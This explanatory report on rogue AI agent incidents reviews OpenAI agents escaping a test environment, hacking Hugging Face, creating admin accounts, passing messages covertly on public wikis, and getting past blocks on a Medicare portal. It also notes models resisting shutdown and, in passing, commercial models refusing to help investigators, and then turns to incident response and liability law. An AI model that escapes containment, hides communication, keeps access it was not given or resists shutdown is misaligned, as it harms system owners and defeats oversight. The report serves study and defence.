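The agents had stored files in an account at a third company. OpenAI's staff examined those files on July 20, found credentials for Hugging Face, and contacted Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those credentials because the intruder in its systems had taken them. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

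Until then, Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done but not who it was. OpenAI could link the storage account to its agents but hadn't known what they had done elsewhere. The companies needed only a day to connect the intrusion to OpenAI's agents because both had kept their evidence and were willing to compare it.

Hugging Face also used AI to analyze its 17,000 log entries and reconstruct the timeline in hours, work that would normally take days. Commercial models refused to help at first, because the logs were full of attack commands and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. A firm that expects to investigate its agents should choose and test such a model in advance.

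If OpenAI had said nothing, investigators might still have traced the attack to it eventually, because Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement and its evidence included OpenAI's server name. But a server name is weak evidence by itself, since an intruder can route traffic through someone else's machine. These agents did that through a program run by a customer of another cloud company. A criminal with an open-weight model, rented computers and a stolen identity might leave no trail to a person. The victim could still fix the vulnerability and replace its credentials, but it couldn't stop the agents from attacking someone else.

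Outsiders later traced some agents on their own. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, credits four independent researchers with finding that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks swapping thousands of messages on public wikis. Other investigators then found more sites by matching usernames, identical strings of data and similar messages, according to The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known*. One of them, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, identified 18. These methods worked because the agents wrote in public, but they can fail even when the activity looks similar. Mark reports that the research group Transluce found suspicious agents on Navy, Justice Department and Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sites but could not establish that they were OpenAI's.

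### What emerged about government sites

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways. They had collected public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and reached Census Bureau data, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that they also targeted the Education Department. OpenAI hadn't known about the activity at the time, and the agencies whose sites the agents accessed said it exposed no private data (Elliott and Huo, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*).

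In a more serious case in Australia, an agent researching public spending on medicine got past repeated blocks on a Medicare statistics portal on June 18. The AI Incident Database records that it opened nonpublic files and wrote files to an internal server, though officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the portal, about the incident on September 10 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*). Australia's prime minister said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

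Even though the company cooperated, the public learned of the incidents piece by piece over two months. US Representative Greg Casar complained that OpenAI still hadn't said how many times its models had reached the internet without authorisation during training and tests. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. Outsiders can't tell whether such a list is complete without seeing the logs behind it.

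### What investigators need

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argue that existing incident reports are inadequate for agents because they rely largely on public information. The useful evidence is often private, such as the agent's written reasoning or browsing history. For example, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes reasoning in which an agent described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". Hugging Face could not have seen that reasoning in its server logs.

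The GovAI paper divides the causes of an incident into three kinds. Applied to the wholesaler's four payments, they might look like this:

| Kind of cause | Possible cause at the wholesaler | Evidence an investigator would want |
|---|---|---|
| System: how people built and trained the agent | The model trusts stored facts too readily | Documentation, and access to the exact model version to repeat the task |
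| Context: what the agent met while working | A supplier's document contained false bank details | Activity logs, the document, and snapshots of the memory store |
| Cognition: how the agent handled the task | It mistook an unverified account number for a verified one | Its inputs, steps and written reasoning |

Investigators also need to know about the agent's tools, since a payment tool that accepts any account number helps explain what happened. The paper recommends that developers and deployers keep this information and give it to investigators on request. Much of it is short-lived. The wholesaler might find in month nine that the developer had withdrawn the model that read the document in month three, so nobody could rerun the task.

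### A response in six steps

Suppose supplier 212 calls in month nine to ask why nobody has paid its invoices. The wholesaler could respond as follows:

1. Contain the damage. Block the agents' payments in the accounting software, then revoke their credentials. Someone should call the bank at the same time, since it may still be able to recall a recent transfer.
2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the logs, the memory store and the state of the running agents before anyone cleans up.
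3. Follow the delegation chain in both directions. Upwards, it leads from each payment to the permission behind it and the person who approved that permission. Downwards, it leads to every subagent, token and account that the orchestrator created or used.
4. Notify the people affected, including the supplier, the vendor of the rented subagent, the insurer and the police. If personal data has leaked, UK data protection law generally gives the firm 72 hours to tell the ICO.
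5. Repair the cause. Delete the false entry and anything derived from it, replace the keys, and take account numbers out of the agent's control.
6. Decide whether to restart. The sponsor should approve the agent again, perhaps without the power to make payments for the first month.

The last step is easy to get wrong. After the July 5 alert, OpenAI's staff closed the weakness they had found, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service. The rebuild also erased the agents' message board. Tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 the agents had found another way to reach the internet and another way to leave each other messages. A different team at OpenAI had seen agents using the message board in late May, but the people running the July response didn't know how significant this was.

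The staff had fixed the hole but not the behaviour that led agents to look for one. Any decision to restart should therefore involve someone who has seen all the earlier warnings, and come after a test of whether the containment works. In a multistate letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) criticised the company for not confirming that its supposedly isolated environment was isolated.

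### Why stopping the orchestrator may not be enough

If the wholesaler shuts down its orchestrator, a subagent on another machine may keep running. It still has its task and its token, so it can work until it finishes or another system refuses its requests. The wholesaler can't shut down the rented subagent because it runs on its vendor's computers.

Revoking a token may not stop the subagent at once either. To save time, many systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, without asking the authorisation server whether the token is still good. A revoked token then works until it expires, so its lifetime determines how long the subagent can continue:

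| | 60-minute tokens | 5-minute tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time a subagent can continue | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Average time, if the stop comes at a random moment | 30 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Most it could send, at one $45,000 payment a minute | $2.7 million | $225,000 |
| Longest time for three agents in a chain, if each can pass on a fresh full-length token | 180 minutes | 15 minutes |
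| Token requests a day from five agents | 120 | 1,440 |

The three-agent figure assumes that each agent waits until its token has almost expired, then exchanges it for a new one for the next agent. The authorisation server can prevent this by never letting a subagent's token outlast its parent's:

*expiry*(subagent) ≤ *expiry*(parent)

Short-lived tokens add little load to the server, but they make the agents depend on it. If the server fails for ten minutes, every agent with a 5-minute token stops. That risk is acceptable for agents that can move money. Even a 5-minute token may last too long, since the first transfers in the Binance theft took only four minutes.

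### Passing a revocation down the chain

The authorisation server can number every grant and record which grant it came from. If the orchestrator's grant is G1, its subagents hold G1.1 to G1.4, and if the subagent holding G1.4 passes on access, the new grant is G1.4.1. When the wholesaler revokes G1, the server also marks every grant below it as revoked and refuses to issue new tokens under any of them.

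The stock database and the accounting software then need a way to detect the revocation. They can check each token with the server before they act, which OAuth calls token introspection. Or the server can send them a message as soon as it revokes a grant, using a standard such as OpenID's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile. Checking every time is more reliable, because a lost message would leave a token working, but it slows every request. A sensible compromise is to check before each payment and rely on short-lived tokens for reading data.

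The wholesaler's server can revoke only the tokens it issued. If the rented subagent has passed part of its task to another company's agent, the vendor has to continue the revocation from there. The contract should give the wholesaler a way to order this at any hour, with a deadline for the vendor to confirm that its agents have stopped. Meanwhile, the wholesaler can block the vendor's connections to its systems.

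Agents may also have access that nobody gave them. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Revoking only the credentials in the firm's own directory would have missed these accounts and keys.

A complete inventory makes it faster to trace and stop a harmful agent. By July 23, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack. It then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29.

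### The danger of stopping halfway

An emergency stop can itself cause harm. If someone shuts down the wholesaler's agent after it has paid an invoice but before it has recorded the payment, the agent could pay again when it restarts. Giving each payment a unique number helps because the payment system can reject a second request with the same number. A person may need to sort out a half-finished stock transfer or price update.

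Killing an agent's process can also erase evidence, since the text it was working on may exist only in the computer's temporary memory. If the agent can't do more damage in the meantime, the firm should freeze the process and copy its state before killing it.

These problems suggest having two kinds of stop. A pause lets the agent finish its current step and record the result, but prevents it from starting another. An immediate stop cuts off the agent's access, even in the middle of a step. The wholesaler should use the immediate stop for payments and could pause everything else. Neither stop should rely on the agent to obey an instruction, because models have resisted shutdown in experiments. For example, the accounting software should refuse the next payment even if the agent keeps requesting it.

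Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or something similar. Like the Act's logging duties, this requirement doesn't apply yet.

### Who has to report an incident, and when?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

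The definition may matter more than the deadline. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after a developer loses control of a model or someone gains unauthorised access to its weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face incident. Lawyers could argue over whether the agents deceived OpenAI, and whether a test of hacking ability counts as a test designed to provoke deception.

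In the Australian case, OpenAI notified Services Australia 30 days after discovering the portal access, which Mark dates to August 11. If the state laws had applied, the deadline counted from discovery would have been August 14 in New York and August 26 in California. But both laws require reports to state officials, so neither would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian agency. Deadlines that start at discovery also would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the access.

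In October 2026, the federal government's AI task force warned about late reporting of incidents. A warning may influence companies that want to stay on good terms with the government, but it doesn't have the force of a statute. The better rule would separately require an agent's developer to notify the owner of any system the agent has entered, as soon as the developer has good evidence of the entry. The owner needs to know so it can change its passwords and look for stolen data, and it can't wait for the developer to finish its review.

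None of these duties would apply to the wholesaler, which doesn't develop frontier models.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a proposal that had not become law as of December 2026, also addresses emergency shutdown. Its supporters can point to June 27, when OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test and chose not to. A company that has spent heavily on a training run or a product has a reason to keep it going, and a legal duty to stop under certain conditions would make continuing harder to defend. A duty to have a tested shutdown procedure would also force developers to know where all their models are running.

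Critics of mandatory shutdown have several good replies. A developer can't switch off an open-weight model that others have downloaded. A switch that turns off a popular model would also disable every harmless agent that uses it, perhaps including some in hospitals or power companies. Attackers would want control of the switch, and a government might use it against a company it disliked. A switch also wouldn't have helped much in early July, when OpenAI could stop its agents but didn't yet understand what they were doing.

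SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the copies they controlled. Developers would also have had to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

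A narrower law could avoid most of these problems. It could require developers and deployers to show, in regular drills, that they can stop a particular agent and all its subagents within a set number of minutes. It could reserve the shutdown of a whole model for cases where nobody can isolate the dangerous agents. To stop PA-0417, the wholesaler would only need to revoke one grant and everything below it, and other firms using the same model could keep working.

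## Who is liable under existing law?

Revoking PA-0417's access would stop further payments, but it wouldn't recover the $180,000 or pay supplier 212's outstanding invoices. The fraudster is liable for the whole sum but has probably disappeared with it, so the practical question is which of the other parties bears the loss. Frankfurt Kurnit, a US law firm, describes responsibility for an AI agent's actions as unsettled in the United States. Courts probably won't hold the agent itself liable, so claims would be against people and companies, under five bodies of law that predate AI agents.

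| Route | What a claimant or prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|
| Contract | A binding agreement, a breach, and a resulting loss that the contract doesn't exclude |
| Agency | The act was within authority that the defendant gave or appeared to give |
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused a loss of a kind the law compensates |
| Product liability | A product had a defect, and the defect caused a kind of harm that the law covers |
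| Hacking law | Someone intentionally entered a computer without permission |

Suppose that all the companies involved are in California.

### Contracts made by software

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew about it or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, which applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind.

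If PA-0417 orders packing tape from a supplier's ordering software, the wholesaler can't escape the contract by showing that no employee saw the order. The supplier has to prove that the order came from the wholesaler, which is easy if the agent signed the request with its own key.

The model law provides little relief for mistakes. A person who types 100 instead of 10 when dealing with a company's software can sometimes undo the order if the software offered no chance to correct the error. The rule covers only errors that individuals make themselves, so a firm whose agent orders too much has to rely on the general law of mistake, which makes it much harder to undo an order.

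Contract law also gives supplier 212 a simple claim for its unpaid invoices. It has to prove that it delivered the goods and that the wholesaler hasn't paid. Sending the money to someone else doesn't normally cancel a debt. The wholesaler's best reply is that the supplier's carelessness made the fraud possible. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker took over a car dealer's email account and persuaded another dealer to wire about $736,000 to the wrong bank. A federal appeals court told the trial court to determine whether either dealer had failed to take ordinary care, and to divide the loss accordingly. That reasoning would help the wholesaler if the false bank details came from the supplier's hacked mailbox, but not if a stranger forged the document.

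### When an agent binds its principal

In agency law, an "agent" is usually a person or company that has agreed to act for a principal and under their control. Software can't agree to anything, so an AI agent doesn't fit the definition. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask instead whether the firm that deployed the AI agent authorised the agent's actions.

A principal can be bound by its agent's act through actual authority, apparent authority or ratification. Actual authority can be express, such as the wholesaler's permission to place orders of up to $50,000, or implied, as when a firm has repeatedly let its agent do a task without objecting. Apparent authority depends on what an outsider could reasonably believe from the principal's behaviour. If PA-0417 placed an order for $60,000, a supplier that didn't know about the limit might still hold the wholesaler to the order. Under ratification,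 a principal that knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorised act is bound by it, so the wholesaler couldn't sell the $60,000 of goods and then disown the order.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a British Columbia tribunal in 2024, is the best-known example of a firm being held liable for what its software told a customer. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the website correctly stated that the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It reasoned that a company is responsible for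 all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

The case is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The tribunal handles small claims and doesn't bind other courts, and Moffatt won by proving negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. But *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court has since reached a similar conclusion, ruling in June that Google is liable for its AI search summaries. The court called the summaries an expression of Google's own business activities and rejected the defence that users can check the answers.

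Agency law can also apply to vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which sells software that screens candidates, on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers who used the software. The vendor of the wholesaler's rented subagent is also a company, so it can agree to act for someone and owe them duties.

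Agency law mostly works against the wholesaler for the four payments. The wholesaler had authorised PA-0417 to pay supplier 212's invoices, and the bank had no reason to think these payments were different.

### What counts as reasonable care?

Someone who has no contract with the company at fault would normally sue it for negligence. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo thinks US courts are unlikely to hold AI companies strictly liable, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system.

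Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, points to the Learned Hand test, which some US courts use to decide what care requires. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, times its size, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose phoning a supplier about new bank details takes $15 of staff time, one change in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a typical fraud costs $45,000. The expected loss is $45 a change, so a firm that doesn't call is careless. The wholesaler could use this arithmetic to argue that the company that built the agent was careless to sell a payment tool that accepted new account numbers without a check. The builder could use the same arithmetic against the wholesaler, which could have made the call itself. California reduces damages by the claimant's own share of the fault. If a jury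 found the wholesaler 70 percent at fault, the wholesaler could recover at most $54,000.

Causation is harder to prove. The wholesaler might argue that the builder should have warned customers about false entries in memory, but nobody knows whether Ruth Amadi, the agent's sponsor, would have acted on a warning. Under the ordinary rule, a claimant has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. The claimant would therefore win if there was a 60 percent chance that she would have acted, but would recover nothing if the chance was 40 percent.

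Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" approach from medical malpractice, where some courts multiply the harm by the probability that the doctor's error caused it. A 40 percent chance of having caused a $180,000 loss would then lead to damages of $72,000. This seems fairer when an agent's behaviour is partly random, but several US states reject it even for doctors.

Claimants don't always need to know what happened inside the model to show fault. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. Fault is less obvious in the four payments, because a careful human clerk with the same false record might also have sent them.

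The biggest obstacle for the wholesaler is that it lost only money. US courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, with no injury or property damage, because one careless act can cost many people money. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses couldn't recover their lost income from the gas company. The rule has exceptions for false statements and for some special relationships. Moffatt's loss was also purely financial, but the claim concerned a false statement Moffatt had relied on. To use the same exception, the wholesaler would have to find a false statement by the company it sued, such as a claim in the builder's sales material that the agent verified bank details.

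### California's AB 316

AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the wholesaler sued the agent's builder, the builder couldn't argue that the agent had decided by itself to trust the account number. The wholesaler, as a user of the agent, couldn't make that argument against supplier 212 either.

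AB 316 doesn't make anyone strictly liable. The claimant still has to prove every part of the claim, and the defendant can still offer evidence that it took reasonable care, that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that others share the blame. A builder sued by the wholesaler could use all these arguments, so losing the defense that the AI acted on its own would make little difference. AB 316 matters more in a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, where a developer might otherwise argue that its agents chose the target without being told to.

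### Defective products in the United States

A claimant can make three arguments under product liability law. The first is that the product has a manufacturing defect, meaning that it departs from the maker's own design, as a cracked bottle does. The maker is liable for such a defect however careful it was. The second is that the product has a design defect, which every copy shares. Here the claimant usually has to show that the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design. The third is that the maker failed to warn users about a danger. Product liability law developed around physical goods, but the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects it to cover at least some claims about agents.

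Herbosch observes that most harmful AI outputs come from training, so courts will usually treat them as design defects and apply a test much like negligence. He proposes treating bad training data as a manufacturing defect instead, which would make developers strictly liable for it. The proposal would help victims who can't inspect a developer's work, but it stretches the idea of a manufacturing defect. Such a defect normally makes one unit different from the rest, like a cracked bottle, but every copy of a model has the same weights. The proposal would not change the wholesaler's case, because the false account number arrived in month three, long after training had ended.

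The wholesaler's better argument is that the builder could easily have designed the agent to require approval for a new account. But the rule against recovering purely financial losses applies to product claims too. When a business loses money because a product disappoints, courts generally limit it to claims under its contract with the seller.

### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive gives victims more protection, though not victims like the wholesaler. It treats software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. Hennis (2026) explains in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* that these providers are liable without proof of fault when a defect harms a person. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer.

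The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules that exist to prevent that kind of harm.
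- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

If the damage is typical of a proven defect, the court also presumes the causal link. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The presumptions could decide a case against an AI developer, because the claimant wouldn't need to explain how the model produced the harmful output.

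The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. Only natural persons can claim. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes, data used for work, and purely financial losses. In Hennis's example, an agent wrongly merges two customer records and destroys one customer's history. The directive wouldn't cover that loss because the data was for work. If the wholesaler were in Germany, it could recover none of the $180,000 under the directive because it's a company and lost only money.

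The new rules apply to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, so they would not cover an agent that the wholesaler bought nine months ago. They could cover an older agent if the manufacturer substantially updates it after that date. December 9 is also the deadline for EU countries to write the directive into national law. Claimants generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in any country that misses the deadline, they would have to use the older national rules until its parliament acts.

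### Refine the old rules or write new ones?

Herbosch thinks existing law can handle today's agents with some adjustments because they resemble ordinary products closely enough, and he argues this at greater length in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025). The developer is usually best placed to prevent harm at low cost, through its choice of training data and safeguards, and can spread that cost across its customers. But a user who understands an agent's limits and ignores them should also be liable. If a doctor treats a patient solely on a chatbot's advice, it makes little sense to blame only the chatbot's developer. Herbosch also worries that too much liability would discourage products that mostly benefit future society rather than the firms that pay for them today.

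Christina Lee's objection concerns the duty of loyalty that an agent normally owes its principal under agency law. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, she argues that courts have no clear basis for imposing such duties on the developers behind AI agents, whom she calls "shadow principals". She would adapt the duty to cover them. This would fill a gap in cases like the shopping agent that favours certain shops, where the user may get a good product at a slightly high price and so have no defect or obvious carelessness to sue over. It would not help the wholesaler, because no developer gained from the payments to the fraudster.

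Srinivasan makes a different criticism, that current rules assume one developer, one deployer and one agent. Suppose the rented subagent had wrongly reported that supplier 212's new account was "confirmed", and the orchestrator had then paid without questioning the report. Neither mistake would have caused the loss alone. Srinivasan identifies three doctrines that would struggle with cases like this:

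- The component parts doctrine separates the maker of a part from the company that assembles the product. An orchestrator may choose its subagents while it runs, so it's unclear which company, if any, is the assembler.
- An employer is liable for what employees do in the course of their work, under a rule called *respondeat superior*. Applying it to agents means finding a principal who authorised the act, and the trail may end where one company's agent hands the task to another's.
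- Joint wrongdoers can share liability, but the claimant has to show what each contributed. Without logs of what passed between the agents, this may be impossible.

AB 316 would bar every company involved from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, because its wording covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. Srinivasan therefore seems too pessimistic in saying that the law doesn't specify which of several companies loses this defence. The main difficulty is that each company can still argue that another company's agent caused the harm.

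Courts have some experience with that problem. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who was hit in the eye and couldn't tell whose shot it was. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he hadn't caused the injury. That rule applied because both hunters had been careless, so if the builder of the orchestrator was careless and the vendor of the subagent wasn't, the wholesaler can't use it against the vendor. But once a claimant has proved that two companies were at fault, California lets the claimant collect all its financial losses from either of them, minus the share for its own fault.

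So Herbosch's view works well for the wholesaler, which chose its subagent, signed a contract with the vendor and could have logged every exchange. Srinivasan's is more convincing when an orchestrator assembles a chain of agents that no human picked. Herbosch himself expects that the law may have to focus more on the agent's own behaviour as AI becomes more capable. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees essential gaps, especially in the liability of model developers.

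### Hacking without a hacker

Prosecutors can use the CFAA, the federal law behind Amazon's suit against Perplexity, only if someone broke in intentionally. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in reports on the Hugging Face intrusion would make them read like an indictment with a confession attached. But no employee decided to break in. Johnson (2026) notes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he wouldn't bring a CFAA charge under the current law.

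A smaller case shows the same gap. Axios reports that an Australian man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. He may never have intended the agent to hack anything.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, think one part of the CFAA could still apply. It covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. They argue that it could be reckless to have a powerful model exploit security flaws with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world. The weakness of this argument is that the access itself must still be intentional, even if the damage need only be reckless.

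Neither precedent closely matches the OpenAI case, because both defendants deliberately sent out their software, while OpenAI's staff had tried to keep their agents inside a test environment. Robert Morris was convicted over a program he released in 1988 to enter other people's computers, which spread across the early internet and did far more damage than he had planned. *Bowen v. Porsche*, a 2021 case, concerned a software update that the company sent and that allegedly damaged a car.

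The August ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity* doesn't settle who is liable for an agent's actions. The court treated Perplexity's shopping assistant as the customer's tool, partly because it "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). A court might rule differently on an agent that works for days without a user's direction. If a court treated OpenAI's agents as tools, OpenAI would be the obvious candidate for the person who used them, but a prosecutor would still have to prove OpenAI's intent.

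Intent may become easier to prove as incidents accumulate. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents broke in could plausibly say it didn't know they might. That is a good argument for negligence or recklessness, but a company can know that a break-in is possible without intending one.

Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but they have to prove a violation, and the law rules out claims for negligently designed software. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's computer-access law. The nonprofit isn't asking for damages, but wants an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

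The person who stole from the wholesaler clearly intended to, so the intent gap wouldn't protect them. But sending a false document may not count as entering a computer, so prosecutors would more likely charge wire fraud.

### The FTC chair's remarks

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that anyone intended to hack a computer. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson objected to language that makes agents sound like independent actors, because companies could use it to avoid blame. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, quotes him as saying that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson also said that audit trails "tell the real story" and that this was not the time for new laws.

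Ferguson's comparison fits a firm that tells its agent to send misleading advertisements. It fits less well when the agent carries out a harmless instruction in a harmful way, as with the fitness class. It also doesn't settle who "told" the agent what to do when the developer trained it, the deployer wrote its instructions and a user set the task.

These conference remarks don't bind anyone, but the FTC soon decided to investigate AI companies, as Ruberry (2026) reported on September 30 in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. Zweifel-Keegan names the subjects as OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Even a successful FTC case wouldn't help the wholesaler much, because private companies can't sue under the FTC Act.

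### Who would pay the $180,000?

The wholesaler would probably bear most of the loss. It has possible claims against five parties, but each has a serious weakness.

| Party | Best claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Builder of the agent | Breach of contract, if it promised to verify bank details | Limits on liability in the contract |
| Developer of the model | Negligence | Purely financial loss, and usually no contract with the wholesaler |
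| Vendor of the rented subagent | Breach of contract | The subagent may have had nothing to do with the payments |
| Supplier 212 | A reduction in what the wholesaler still owes | The supplier may have done nothing careless |
| Bank | Failure to follow the agreed security procedure | The payments came from an authorised agent |

Contract terms will often matter more than fault. Suppose the agent costs $2,000 a month and the builder's terms limit its liability to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. After nine months the wholesaler has paid $18,000, so it could recover at most a tenth of its loss, even if it proved every part of its claim. The terms may also exclude "indirect" losses, and the parties would then dispute whether money sent to a fraudster counts as an indirect loss. An indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses, may apply only to claims by outsiders, not to the customer's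 own losses. Frankfurt Kurnit expects vendors to require human oversight in their contracts. If the builder did so, the wholesaler might have breached the contract by letting the agent pay without approval.

California courts won't enforce a limit on liability for fraud or deliberate harm, but the builder committed neither. The wholesaler's best chance of recovering the money was therefore to ask for a higher limit on liability for payment errors before it signed, though a small customer may not have the bargaining power to get one.

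To hold the model's developer liable, the wholesaler would need to show a specific failing, such as a known weakness that the developer hid. The wholesaler may want to sue the developer because it has the most money, but the developer probably sold access to the builder and promised the wholesaler nothing. It could also argue that its model correctly retrieved the account number in the memory store.

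The wholesaler's bank has a strong position. Under the US rules on business transfers, a bank can generally treat a payment order as valid if it followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that it had agreed with the customer. PA-0417 had valid credentials and the wholesaler's permission to make payments. The fraudster's bank is also hard to sue, because it can rely on the account number alone unless it actually knows that the name doesn't match. In 2025 a federal appeals court used this rule to overturn an award of about $559,000 to Studco, a building products company that had paid a fraudster after receiving false bank details by email.

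The wholesaler might have a better chance of recovering its money in another jurisdiction. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a euro transfer, and to warn the customer if it doesn't. A bank that fails to check may have to refund the payment. In Britain, banks must reimburse many victims of this kind of fraud up to £85,000, but the scheme covers only consumers, charities and very small businesses. A wholesaler that can spend $50,000 on an order is probably too large to qualify.

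## How would new liability rules and insurance change this?

Existing law would probably leave the wholesaler with most of its $180,000 loss. Three U.S. federal proposals would shift more of the cost of agents' mistakes to AI developers, though only one seems to cover a case like the wholesaler's. None had become law by December 2026.

### Is existing law enough?

The Trump administration prefers existing liability laws to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, argue that existing laws would be more effective, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

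Bessent's sentence is closer to strict liability than to negligence. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it was careful. US courts would apply negligence to most claims about agents.

Stanciuc also reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that under existing US law an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being legally responsible. The warning is right about some harms but too strong for others. If a careless developer's agent broke into a hospital's computers and damaged them, the hospital could sue for negligence. But if the developer took reasonable care, or the victim lost only money, the victim may have nobody to sue successfully. A prosecutor would also struggle to prove that anyone intended the break-in.

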